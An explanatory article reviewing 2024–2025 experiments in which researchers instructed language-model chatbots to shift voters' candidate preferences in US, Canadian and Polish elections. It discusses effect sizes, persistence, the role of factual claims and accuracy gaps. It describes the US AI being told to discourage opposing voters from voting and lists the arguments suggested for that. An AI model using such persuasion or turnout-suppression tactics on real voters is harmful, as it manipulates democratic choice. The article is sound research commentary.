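# Can conversations with AI change which candidate voters prefer? The election experiments of 2024 and 2025

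## How the election experiments were set up

A political campaign could set up a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to argue for its candidate. In 2024 and 2025, a team of researchers that included Hause Lin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether talking with such a model changes which candidate a voter prefers. They ran the test around three national elections: the 2024 US presidential race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the 2025 Canadian federal election (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and the 2025 Polish presidential election (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). The journal Nature published the results in December 2025.

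In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for one candidate) to 100 (strong support for the other). After the conversation, the average ratings of people who had talked with an AI supporting one candidate and people who had talked with an AI supporting the rival differed by about 3 points in the United States and about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Each difference combines the effects of both AIs, which moved people in opposite directions, so it is larger than the effect of either AI alone.

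### Why political scientists expected little movement

Political scientists have long debated whether campaigns change minds. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary Nature published alongside *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. A US presidential race seems especially hard to influence because voters already know the candidates so well. In the paper's published peer-review file, one referee noted that people often assume opinions about Trump are nearly impossible to change. Many participants were already at exactly 0 or 100 on the scale before talking to the AI.

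The theory of politically motivated reasoning also predicts that offering facts, as the AI did, will fail. It holds that people's allegiances lead them to readily accept facts that flatter their side and to doubt or explain away facts that hurt it, so unwelcome facts don't change their preferences. If an AI tells a committed Trump supporter that Harris wants better surveillance technology at the border, then on this theory the supporter will decide that the claim is false or doesn't matter, and will like Harris no better than before. The idea also appears outside academic journals. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* opens by saying that reciting facts rarely wins people over.

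The theory implies that opposing voters in these experiments, meaning participants who initially preferred the candidate the AI argued against, should hardly change their preferences. It also implies that an AI should be nearly as persuasive if it uses stories, social pressure or anger instead of facts.

The prediction about opposing voters is hard to judge. Many supporters of the AI's candidate start at the very end of the scale and can't move further toward that candidate, so opposing voters can move more than supporters do even if they dismiss most of what they hear. The prediction about facts is easier to test, and Lin and colleagues did so in the Canadian and Polish experiments with a no-facts condition, in which they instructed the AI to persuade without specific facts or evidence.

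This account of motivated reasoning comes from researchers who doubt the theory. In the peer-review file, they side with recent arguments, including Pennycook's, that people reason from evidence more often than psychologists had thought. A defender of the theory might well state it less starkly. There were already some reasons to expect that voters' preferences could change. Earlier studies had found that conversations with canvassers can reduce prejudice for a long time, and that dialogues with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which also look immune to argument.

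### One participant's session

An American who leans towards Trump, for example, might join the study through an online survey panel in late August 2024. She first fills in a questionnaire, giving her preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), how likely she is to vote, and whom she would choose if the election were today. She also rates her trust in AI and her feelings towards Democrats and Republicans, and gives details such as her age, education and party.

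Next she picks the issue that matters most to her vote from a list of 19, including the economy, abortion rights, gun policy and Supreme Court appointments. The researchers had about half of the American participants pick a personal characteristic instead, such as integrity or competence, to test whether arguments about policy work better than arguments about character. In Canada and Poland everyone discussed policy. The Polish list included some local issues, such as judicial independence and relations between Church and state.

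She then writes in one box why the issue matters to her and to the election. In another, she writes whether she thinks Harris and Trump differ on it, and where she agrees or disagrees with them.

Participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, with an equal chance of either regardless of which candidate they preferred. The on-screen instructions described the AI as neutral and non-judgemental, although Nature Asia (2025) wrote that participants knew it would try to persuade them.

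The chat lasted three rounds. Participants' first messages averaged about 32 words in the United States, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland, and later messages were, if anything, slightly shorter. In the American set-up, one AI program decided whether a reply needed a web search, a second ran any search needed, and a third wrote the reply the participant saw.

After the last round, participants answered the main questions again. The researchers debriefed them before the election, explaining that they had instructed the AI to change people's preferences and interest in voting, and that nobody should treat its messages as impartial advice. The American experiment was completed by 2,306 people, the Canadian one by 1,530 and the Polish one by 2,118.

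### What the researchers gave the AI

Before each conversation, the researchers gave the AI the participant's intended vote, preference score, stated likelihood of voting, chosen issue and written reasons. In one sample conversation, the AI opens by acknowledging a voter's worry that Democrats are lenient on immigration, then argues that Harris does not favour open borders.

The researchers instructed the AI to make a polite, positive and fact-based case for the assigned candidate. They also told it to start from the participant's views, answer objections and keep its messages short.

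In the American experiment, the researchers also instructed the AI to make people who already favoured its candidate more likely to vote, and opposing voters less likely to vote. The participant's starting preference, rather than chance, determined which instruction applied. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the article and then wrote a commentary on it, saw a problem with giving opposing voters two messages at once, one in favour of a candidate and one against voting. In a sample reply from the supplementary materials, the AI makes a case for Trump to a voter who cares about the Supreme Court and also promises to explain why that person's vote might make little difference.

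In their reply to the referees, the authors accepted that the mixed message may have weakened the American conversations. They had already removed the discouragement from the later experiments. The mixed message also makes it harder to compare American supporters with American opposing voters, because the two groups differed both in their starting preferences and in what the AI was trying to get them to do.

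### The three outcome measures

The main outcome is candidate preference, measured on the 0 to 100 scale. In each country, 0 stands for the more left-leaning candidate (Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski) and 100 for the more right-leaning one.

Likelihood of voting also runs from 0 to 100, but it has very little room to rise, since the median American participant began at 100. Lin and colleagues analysed it separately for each candidate's supporters because the AI had different instructions about turnout for each group.

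Participants reported their vote choice by saying what they would do if the election were held that day. Americans could name a third-party candidate or say they would not vote. Canadians do not elect their prime minister directly, so they answered for the ballot in their own riding, or local constituency. Poles answered for the first round and for a possible runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki.

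Changes in vote choice are measured in percentage points of the share of people who pick a candidate, while changes in preference are measured in scale points. The two are not interchangeable, because someone whose preference drops two points, from 100 to 98, will presumably vote as before.

For the American experiment, the researchers preregistered the first two measures, meaning they publicly recorded what they would test before collecting the data. They added vote choice as an exploratory measure, so it deserves a little less weight.

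### How to read the gap between conditions

Suppose voters rate their preference on a scale from 0 (full support for candidate A) to 100 (full support for candidate B). One group talks with an AI supporting A, and its average falls from 50 to 45. A similar group talks with an AI supporting B, and its average rises from 50 to 55. The before-to-after change is 5 points in each group. The gap between conditions, which is the difference between the two groups' averages afterwards, is 10 points.

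The Canadian and Polish results look much like this example, with a gap of about 10 points and a before-to-after change of about 5 in each direction. The 10-point gap is therefore roughly double the distance that one candidate's chatbot moved the people who talked with it.

The gap between the two groups is worth reporting because voters were randomly assigned to talk with one AI or the other. The groups should therefore be alike on average in everything else, including party, age, stubbornness and what they had seen on the news that morning. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes anything that affects both equally, leaving the difference between talking with one AI and talking with the other.

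Dropouts could bias the results, for instance if annoyed Trump supporters quit as soon as the AI began arguing for Harris. Between 6 and 11 per cent of participants left before the end, depending on the country, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that people quit more often with one candidate's AI than with the other's.

In practice the researchers estimated the gap with a regression, which in simplified form is

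preference after = a + b × condition + c × preference before

where condition is 0 for one candidate's AI and 1 for the other's, and b is the gap. The full version adds terms for the type of conversation and lets the effect vary with the starting preference. Strictly, then, b is the gap for a participant with an average starting preference, and in Canada and Poland it refers to the standard, fact-based conversation. The starting preference belongs in the equation because it accounts for most of where people end up. Among Americans, a difference of one standard deviation in preference beforehand went with a difference of about 41 points afterwards. The switch from Harris's AI to Trump's went with 2.9.

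None of the candidate experiments had a neutral control group of people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had one for participants with strong views either way, in which the AI tried to convince them that cats are better than dogs. Without such a group, the measured gap between the two sides is still sound, but how much each side's AI contributed to it is much less certain, as three invented cases show.

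| Invented case | Group with A's AI | Group with B's AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AIs pull equally | 50 → 45 | 50 → 55 | 10 |
| Only B's AI has any effect | 50 → 50 | 50 → 60 | 10 |
| Both pull equally, and everyone drifts 2 points towards B | 50 → 47 | 50 → 57 | 10 |

In the last row, a reader who looked only at before-to-after changes would wrongly conclude that B's AI was more than twice as persuasive as A's. This kind of drift occurred in Canada, where Carney supporters who first rated themselves certain to vote gave a rating about 1 point lower after talking with an AI that argued for him. A rating of 100 can't rise, so any variation in the answers shows up as a fall. Lin and colleagues explain a similar dip in the Polish data the same way.

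Random assignment does not rule out politeness either. A participant who has just heard three rounds of argument for Harris may shift her answer towards Harris to be agreeable, which would look like persuasion in the results.

### The objection to a single scale

Nai and Vargiu had another worry about the main measure. In their referee report, they argued that voters hold separate opinions of each candidate, but the scale makes people compare the two. An 80 might mean strong but imperfect support for Trump and total dislike of Harris, or full support for Trump and a milder dislike of Harris. A 50 is even harder to interpret, since it could mean equal support, equal dislike or a lack of interest in both. They also wondered whether the forced comparison inflates the effect.

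The best argument for the scale is that a vote is also a forced comparison. Someone who can't stand either candidate still has to pick one, vote for a minor candidate or stay at home, and often decides by which of the two they mind less. For this reason, Nai and Vargiu granted that the measure is probably a good approximation of voting. The authors replied that the contrast gives the clearest measure of the AI's effect, and that vote choice, where people could pick someone else or abstain, shifted to a similar degree. In the United States the gap was 2 to 3 percentage points in vote choice, compared with about 3 scale points in preference.

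That answers the charge of inflation fairly well, but it doesn't show what a 50 means or what changed in a person who moved. An AI that makes a voter like Harris more and an AI that makes her like Trump less can produce the same change on the scale. The American survey included separate ratings of Democrats and Republicans, and the two groups ended almost level on both, with gaps of 0.0 and 0.3 points. Perhaps the conversations changed people's opinions of the two candidates but not of the parties, which would not be surprising after three rounds on a single topic. Separate ratings of Harris and Trump would have helped to settle this, but the tables of secondary outcomes for the American experiment cover only the parties.

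## The 2024 US experiments and how long the effect lasted

Lin and colleagues ran the Harris–Trump experiment from 22 August to 5 September 2024, a few weeks after Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. They recruited the 2,306 participants through the online survey panels Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. The sample included 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. The AI was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web. A conversation took about eight minutes.

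The researchers randomly assigned both the candidate and the kind of topic, either a policy or the candidates' character. This produced four groups of 559 to 590 people.

Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI were on average 2.88 scale points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 2.02 to 3.74. That is well above zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap is small, though. If both AIs had equally large effects, each moved the average participant by a little under 1.5 points. Leaving out 65 people who failed an attention check barely changes the result (2.98 points).

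### Policy and character

Conversations about policy moved people more, with a gap between conditions of about 3.8 points, compared with about 1.9 points for conversations about a personal characteristic.

One referee could easily imagine an AI arguing about taxes but found it harder to see how one would convince anyone that Trump is more trustworthy than Harris. The AIs mostly pointed to things the candidates had done. In a conversation about courage, the pro-Trump AI described how he waved off Secret Service agents and raised his fist after an attacker had bloodied his face. In another about consistency, the pro-Harris AI cited her Senate work on healthcare and racial justice.

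The advantage of policy is probably real, but the data are consistent with a difference of anything from about 0.1 to 3.6 points. The research also involved dozens of statistical tests, and with that many, a few will look impressive by luck. After a referee pressed them on this, Lin and colleagues added q-values, which estimate the share of false alarms among results at least as strong as a given one. The policy result has a q-value of 0.022, below their cut-off of 0.05.

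Participants also chose their own topic, which may have widened or narrowed the gap. The researchers expected people to be most persuadable on the issue they cared about most. They later conceded that the opposite could be true, since someone who cares a lot about immigration, for example, may already have heard most of the arguments.

### Which voters moved

The pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs both shifted the opposing candidate's supporters more than their own candidate's supporters. The pro-Trump AI was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than the pro-Harris AI, even though it made more inaccurate claims.

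The gap between conditions was also wider among people who leaned towards Trump. It was about 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation closer to Trump than the average participant, and about 2.1 points for someone one standard deviation closer to Harris. Trump supporters had little room to move further towards Trump, so the wider gap probably comes mostly from the pro-Harris AI moving them towards Harris.

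That lack of room, called a ceiling effect, makes it hard to compare supporters with opposing voters. Nai and Vargiu, who refereed the paper, suggested an analysis that excluded people who had already given the AI's candidate the maximum score. Lin and colleagues instead reported supporters and opposing voters separately, which makes the ceiling effect visible but doesn't correct for it.

The end of the scale can also make opposing voters look more persuadable than they are. A Trump supporter who starts at 100 can only move down, so a careless second answer looks like movement towards Harris. Trump supporters who talked with Trump's AI make the same kind of mistake, so the gap between conditions isn't affected.

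In exploratory analyses across the experiments, voters' preferences tended to shift more if they trusted AI more, and less if they were more involved in politics. Preferences still shifted somewhat among people who distrusted AI and people who were involved in politics.

### Turnout

Besides arguing for its candidate, the American AI had to encourage supporters to vote and discourage opposing voters from voting. The researchers suggested it could tell opposing voters that voting takes time and effort, that a single vote won't decide the election, that abstaining can be a form of protest, and that people who feel torn or badly informed might act more responsibly by staying home.

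Encouraging a candidate's own supporters to vote had a small effect. On the 0 to 100 scale for likelihood of voting, Trump supporters rose by 2.6 points after talking with Trump's AI, and Harris supporters rose by 2.4 after talking with Harris's. Trying to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect. Harris supporters rose by 0.4 points after talking with Trump's AI, and Trump supporters rose by 0.2 after talking with Harris's, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

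Because so many people had already given the maximum answer of 100, Lin and colleagues also looked separately at those who started below it. In this group, the gap between conditions was 4.0 points among Trump supporters and 5.2 among Harris supporters. Among people who started at 100, the gap was 0.8 points for Trump supporters and 0.5 for Harris supporters.

Those last two numbers are small but a bit odd, because a gap among people who started at 100 can only appear if those who talked with the rival candidate's AI fell further below 100. Discouragement may have had a tiny effect on them after all, or encouragement may have kept a few people from giving a slightly lower score, such as 97, the second time.

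These results are all based on what participants said they would do. The researchers didn't check who voted, and they debriefed participants early to try to avoid influencing the election result.

### Did anyone change their vote?

One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* worried that a gap of 2.88 points would hardly matter if it came from committed voters dropping from 100 to 98.

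Lin and colleagues answered with the results on vote choice. After adjusting for what people had said beforehand, their regressions imply these shares:

| Group | Harris | Trump | Other answers, including not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with Harris's AI | 51.6% | 38.8% | 9.7% |
| Talked with Trump's AI | 48.5% | 41.0% | 10.5% |

The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI. The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher among those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI. Small shifts at the end of the scale can't produce these gaps, so some people did change how they said they would vote, and the referee's worry doesn't explain away the result.

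They didn't necessarily all switch from one candidate to the other. Opposing voters moved much more than supporters on the preference scale, but the effect on vote choice was about the same in both camps. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI won over some opposing voters and also persuaded some lukewarm supporters to say they would vote at all. A Harris supporter who had planned to stay at home and now plans to vote adds one vote to Harris's total without reducing Trump's. The table can't separate these two effects, because the last column would look nearly the same in both rows if each AI mobilised a similar number of its candidate's supporters.

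The referee had also asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed the midpoint of 50, which would have come closer to counting those who actually switched candidates. The researchers offered the vote-choice results instead, and the referee accepted them.

### What was left after a month

Most participants (1,936, or 84 per cent) answered a follow-up survey between 4 October and 2 November, on average 41 days after their conversation. Response rates were similar whichever AI they had talked with.

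To measure persistence, Lin and colleagues looked at whether the people who changed most during the conversation were still the most changed at follow-up. Their regression was

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × preference before

where both changes are measured from the preference a participant gave before the conversation. The number b is the persistence. If everyone kept their whole shift, b would be 1, and if the immediate shifts left no trace, it would be 0. With b at one third, someone who moved from 80 to 71 during the conversation would be at about 77 a month later, leaving aside anything else that had changed in the meantime.

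The estimate was 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned fully to their original preference.

A third of the 2.88-point gap is a little under 1 point, or about 0.7 on the pessimistic estimate. Because the gap is between two AIs persuading voters in opposite directions, the lasting effect of either one would be around half a point or less on a 100-point scale.

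A simpler way to look for a lasting effect is to compare the two randomly assigned groups again at follow-up. Lin and colleagues also did this, and found that the remaining gap in preference was about 26 per cent of the original. That fits the regression fairly well, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gaps in likelihood of voting weren't distinguishable from zero either.

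The results for vote choice were stranger. At follow-up, the gap in the share choosing Harris was 2.97 percentage points, almost the same as on the day of the conversation, while the gap in the share choosing Trump was 0.04 points. Taken literally, this would mean that the effect on Harris's vote lasted completely and the effect on Trump's vanished. But the regression method shows more persistence for choosing Trump (0.63) than for choosing Harris (0.50). It is hard to explain why both results would be true, and the follow-up was probably too small to measure effects of this size.

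The researchers make more or less this argument about statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. By the follow-up, both the effect and the sample had shrunk. People who never moved also add noise to the direct comparison without showing whether shifts last. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 scenarios in which some of the effect always lasted. The direct comparison reached statistical significance in 41 per cent of them, and the regression in 85 per cent. So not finding a clear gap at follow-up is weak evidence that the effect had gone.

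The regression gains statistical power by giving up the main advantage of the experiment, which is random assignment. The experiment randomly assigned which AI people talked with, but not how much each person's answer changed. The link between immediate and later change is therefore a correlation, and part of it may have nothing to do with the AI.

The researchers reply that the first two answers were only about eight minutes apart, which leaves little time for anything else to change someone's mind. That largely addresses outside events, but not careless answers. A voter whose settled view is 70 might mark 60 at the start, then 70 after the conversation and again in October. The AI had no effect on her, yet the regression counts her as someone who moved 10 points and stayed there. Including the starting preference in the equation doesn't fully solve this, because among people who first marked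 60, those whose real view is 70 will tend to give higher numbers in both later answers. The simulations don't test for this problem, since they treat everyone's first answer as perfectly accurate.

How much this matters depends on how noisy the answers were, and they were fairly noisy. After the conversation, individual preferences typically fell around 10 points above or below what the main regression predicts, while each AI moved the average by less than 1.5 points. Some of that scatter must be real differences in how people responded to the AI. But much of it could be slips and second thoughts, in which case 0.34 partly measures how long those slips and second thoughts last.

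Vargiu and Nai write that roughly a third of the effect persisted, and they take this as an answer to critics who would call the shifts volatile. That seems too confident. Both methods support a lasting gap of between half a point and one point as a reasonable best guess, but with the only method that keeps the benefit of random assignment, the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

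Lin and colleagues also asked returning participants how closely they had followed news about the candidates and what they remembered of the conversation, looking for signs of what made a shift last. Shifts lasted about as well among people who had followed the news closely as among those who hadn't. They seemed to last slightly better among people who remembered something from the conversation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

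### The Massachusetts ballot measure

In the week before the November election, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with 501 people on Massachusetts Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), explained their reasons in their own words and then talked with an AI.

The design deals with the ceiling problem much better than the presidential experiment did. The researchers randomly assigned "strong opponents", who started below 20, to an AI arguing for a yes vote or to the control conversation about cats and dogs. "Strong supporters", who started above 80, had either a conversation with an AI arguing for a no vote or the control conversation. Both groups therefore had plenty of room to move in the AI's direction. Comparing them with the control group also removes any drift towards the middle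 when people answer twice.

People whose initial rating was between 20 and 80 talked with an AI that argued for either yes or no. As in the presidential experiment, there was no control group.

| Starting position | Comparison | People | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | Yes AI against control | 99 | 14.8 points towards yes |
| Strong supporters | No AI against control | 209 | 5.6 points towards no |
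| Everyone else | Yes AI against no AI | 193 | 22.7 points |

The first two rows each show the effect of a single AI, while the third adds together the effects of two AIs arguing opposite sides, perhaps 11 points each. These results don't establish that opponents of legalisation were easier to persuade than supporters. Lin and colleagues had speculated about this in an earlier draft, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, and they removed the passage. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

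Even so, these effects are much larger than those in the presidential experiment. The 22.7-point gap is about eight times the 2.88-point gap there. The most natural explanation is that voters had heard about Trump for years and had probably heard very little about licensing psychedelics, so the AI had more to tell them. The larger effects that the researchers later found in Canada and Poland fit this explanation. But the researchers also gave the AI different instructions in Massachusetts. They told it to be as persuasive as possible and did not also ask it to discourage anyone from voting, so the topic may not account for the whole difference.

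The researchers also asked related questions, and the effect was smaller on topics further from the conversation. Among people without strong views, the gap was 16 points on whether psychedelics should be legal in general and 9 on legalising drugs as a whole. There was no detectable gap on cannabis. This suggests that participants took in an argument about psychedelics in particular and did not just become more relaxed about drugs.

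The control group doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation, because people who had been hearing about cats felt no pressure to concede anything on Question 4. A later survey would have helped test this, since the urge to be agreeable should wear off quickly, but the published follow-up covers only the Harris–Trump experiment.

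## Canada and Poland in 2025, and the role of factual claims

Lin and colleagues ran the experiment again before the spring 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They picked these countries because both had major national votes coming up and members of the team knew them well. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with an AI that supported either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with an AI that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or Karol Nawrocki, his more right-leaning rival.

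This time the researchers also randomly assigned each participant a language model. Canadians talked with a GPT model from OpenAI, a Llama model from Meta or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Poles talked with a GPT or DeepSeek model.

### How far voters moved

In the standard, fact-based conversations, the gap between conditions was 10.0 scale points in Canada (confidence interval 7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). Each AI accounted for about half of the gap. In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved the people who talked with it 4.6 points towards Carney, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved its group 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each AI moved its group 5.2 points towards its candidate.

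The choice of model made no detectable difference. The Polish gap was 7.6 points with GPT and 11.3 with DeepSeek, but only 523 Poles had the standard conversation, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Press reports have also described a 10-point shift among opposing voters. This figure probably refers to vote choice. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers mention a change of roughly 10 percentage points among people who hadn't initially backed the AI's candidate. The 10-point gap between conditions is a separate result that covers all participants. The press figure reasonably describes how opposing voters said they would vote, but it is about twice as large as the shift one AI produced in the average participant on the preference scale.

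The table gives vote choice for all participants in the standard version, adjusted for what they had said beforehand.

| Share choosing | After talking with the rival's AI | After talking with this candidate's AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | 44.9% | 53.4% | 8.4 |
| Poilievre | 26.0% | 35.8% | 9.8 |
| Trzaskowski, first round | 30.5% | 40.0% | 9.5 |
| Nawrocki, first round | 13.4% | 19.6% | 6.3 |
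| Trzaskowski, runoff | 46.0% | 57.3% | 11.4 |
| Nawrocki, runoff | 27.3% | 40.5% | 13.3 |

Nawrocki's gap is about twice as large on the runoff question as on the first-round question, probably because the first round had other candidates. In one sample conversation, a voter worried about immigration seems drawn to another candidate, Braun, and the AI replies that only Nawrocki has the backing to change anything. A voter like that could come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski and still vote for Braun in May, but would vote for Nawrocki in a runoff. The runoff analysis was exploratory, but it covers the choice Poles eventually faced on 1 June.

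Unlike in the United States, the effect also extended to the candidates' parties in Canada and their voters in Poland. Canadians who talked with Carney's AI ended up 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals than those who talked with Poilievre's, and the second group ended up 3.9 points warmer towards the Conservatives than the first. In Poland, the gaps in warmth towards each candidate's voters were about 5 points. Turnout hardly changed. Of the four AIs, only Trzaskowski's detectably raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting, by 4.4 points compared with supporters who talked with the rival AI.

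### Why the American effect was smaller

Canadians and Poles discussed only policy, so the fairest American comparison is the 3.8-point gap for conversations about policy. The effect in Canada and Poland was still more than twice as large.

Lin and colleagues suggest that American voters had already heard most of the arguments, especially about Trump, which would also fit the large effect in Massachusetts. American preferences were also more settled. The main regression, based mostly on people's starting preferences, accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in Americans' later answers, but only about 80 per cent in Canada and Poland.

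Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments. The researchers offer two others, the American two-party system and the mixed message the American AI gave opposing voters, and leave all three to future work. A direct test would measure which arguments each voter already knew, then check whether unfamiliar ones moved people more. Trust in AI seems an unlikely explanation. People who trusted AI more tended to move more, but Canadians trusted it less on average than Americans did.

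### Taking out one ingredient at a time

The researchers had looked for clues in the American data about what made the AI persuasive. They had two language models rate every conversation for 27 persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, politeness and stirring up anger. Larger shifts went with the use of facts and evidence, and with personalisation, meaning replies tailored to the participant's own concerns.

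A referee pointed out that these were only correlations. For example, a participant who writes a thoughtful message may get a more factual reply and also be more open to persuasion. So in Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to versions of the AI with one element removed.

About half of the Canadian participants and a quarter of the Polish participants were in the no-facts condition. For these conversations, the researchers told the AI to speak in general terms and rely on analogies and metaphors instead of facts.

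Another quarter of the Polish participants got a non-personalised version. The AI didn't receive their preference, chosen issue or written reasons. It could briefly acknowledge what they said but then had to return to a message for a general audience, such as one about Trzaskowski's experience running Warsaw.

About a quarter of the Polish participants talked to the standard version, and the last quarter talked to an AI that had no advice on how to persuade. The researchers gave it the participant's details and told it to make the case for its candidate. They added this version in response to Nai and Vargiu, who had asked whether the AI was polite and factual only because it had been instructed to be.

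Removing facts made a large difference. The gap fell by 5.9 points in Canada, to about 4.2, and by 7.7 points in Poland, to about 2.2. The before-to-after changes show the same thing for each AI:

| AI supporting | Standard version | No-facts version |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues also say that, when arguing without facts, Nawrocki's AI pushed his own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. The figure is not enough evidence that the AI caused the shift, because many of those supporters started near the end of the scale and there was no control group.

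The results for vote choice are less consistent. Removing facts clearly reduced Poilievre's gap, by 6.9 percentage points, but the reductions for Carney and for both Polish candidates in the first round could be due to chance.

Removing personalisation lowered the Polish gap by only 1.6 points, and removing the advice on persuasion lowered it by 1.8. Neither drop is distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for personalisation includes a drop of up to 6 points, so it may still help somewhat. But the gap was more than 8 points even without it, so an AI can persuade voters without knowing anything about them. Without the advice, the AI told fewer stories but otherwise used nearly the same strategies, so these models seem to be polite and cite evidence by default.

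### What this means for motivated reasoning

Taking the facts out reduced the AI's effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. The theory of politically motivated reasoning predicts very little reduction, so the strong version of the theory looks wrong, at least for these voters.

The theory is still defensible because the researchers never ran the no-facts condition in the United States, where preferences were most fixed and the AI moved people least. Facts may persuade voters who are still making up their minds about a fairly new leader, but not people who have loved or hated Trump for years. Americans did move a little, so the results there don't show this, but they don't rule it out.

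### The objection to the no-facts instruction

A referee found the no-facts instruction confusing and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The AI had to focus on the candidate's qualifications while avoiding specific facts about them. It also could not use critical thinking, counterevidence, alternative explanations or any strategy based on reasons. The referee wondered what an AI could sensibly say under those rules and asked for examples.

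In a reply that satisfied the referee, the researchers said they had adapted the instruction from earlier work on conspiracy theories and that the AI still produced meaningful arguments. In one of their examples, the AI compares Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a skilled gardener tending the economy. They also reported that, under this instruction, the AI used almost no facts or evidence, told more stories and put more effort into building rapport.

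The examples show that the AI wasn't talking nonsense. But the researchers' own ratings support the more important half of the objection, because the AI also did much less to answer likely counterarguments or to prompt people to think the issue through. The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning matter together, but not how much facts matter alone. An AI that argued carefully from shared principles, without citing statistics, might have been quite persuasive.

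The result also doesn't show that evidence beats the best emotional appeals, because a good speechwriter could write something stronger than the ships and gardens material without using facts.

### How the researchers measured accuracy

If factual claims account for much of the AI's persuasive effect, their accuracy matters. The researchers used another AI, a Perplexity model with web search, to score thousands of the persuading AI's messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

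To check the scoring, the researchers had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. This comparison slightly favors the model, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. The model's correlation with individual fact-checkers was 0.69, still slightly higher than their correlation with one another.

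The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with the AI's verdicts on 80 statements from the American experiment. The average response to each verdict was agreement, but it was fairly weak overall, at 4.37 on a 6-point scale. People who have just read a confident verdict may also be inclined to go along with it.

These checks are good evidence that the scoring isn't arbitrary or grossly partisan. But the news-article test used a different version of the model from the one that scored the American messages, and judging a news article is easier than judging a persuasive message. One referee also asked whether "Trump managed COVID well" is a factual claim at all.

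In the example verdicts, some low scores are for factual errors and others are for one-sided opinion. The AI got a low score for saying that Harris supports Medicare for All, a position she had dropped. A paragraph praising Harris's transparency got 0 out of 100, largely for being subjective and biased, and so did one praising Trump's integrity. A paragraph on school choice got 20, mostly for leaving out criticism of Trump's policy. It also told the story of a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had used a voucher, but there is nothing in the verdict about whether she exists.

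Even accurate claims can "mislead by omission", as a warning about the research published in The Good Men Project put it. But misleading arguments and false statements are different problems, and a single score combines them.

### Accuracy on the left and right

In all three countries, the AI supporting the right-leaning candidate scored lower, by about 22 points in the United States, 4.7 in Canada and 6.3 in the standard Polish conversations.

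The researchers' regression implies that the American difference shrank from about 35 points in the first message to less than 10 by the last, mainly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate. The researchers also had 12 other models write opening messages for 400 of the participants. All 12 scored lower when arguing for Trump, so the difference wasn't specific to GPT-4o.

The Canadian figure averages an accuracy gap of only about 2 points in the standard conversations and about 7 in the no-facts ones. It is strange that the gap was widest where the AI made the fewest factual claims. Part of the gap there may have come from vague praise that the fact-checking model rated as less convincing when it was about Poilievre.

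One AI rated the messages for right-leaning candidates as less accurate, by a lot in one country and by a little in two. These experiments can't show which of several possible explanations is right. Vargiu and Nai point to imbalances in the models' knowledge, and the models may well have been trained on text in which claims favouring the right are less reliable. The fact-checking model might also share a political slant with the models it was checking, although the mixed panel of Democrats and Republicans makes that less likely to be the full explanation. The cause could also be the particular candidates, since three pairs of politicians are a small sample and the one large gap involves Trump, who is not a typical conservative.

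### Whether false claims persuade better

In a companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues examined the link between information and accuracy on a much larger scale. They analysed 76,977 responses from experiments with 19 language models, covering 707 British political issues. They studied opinions on issues, so the effects aren't directly comparable with shifts between candidates.

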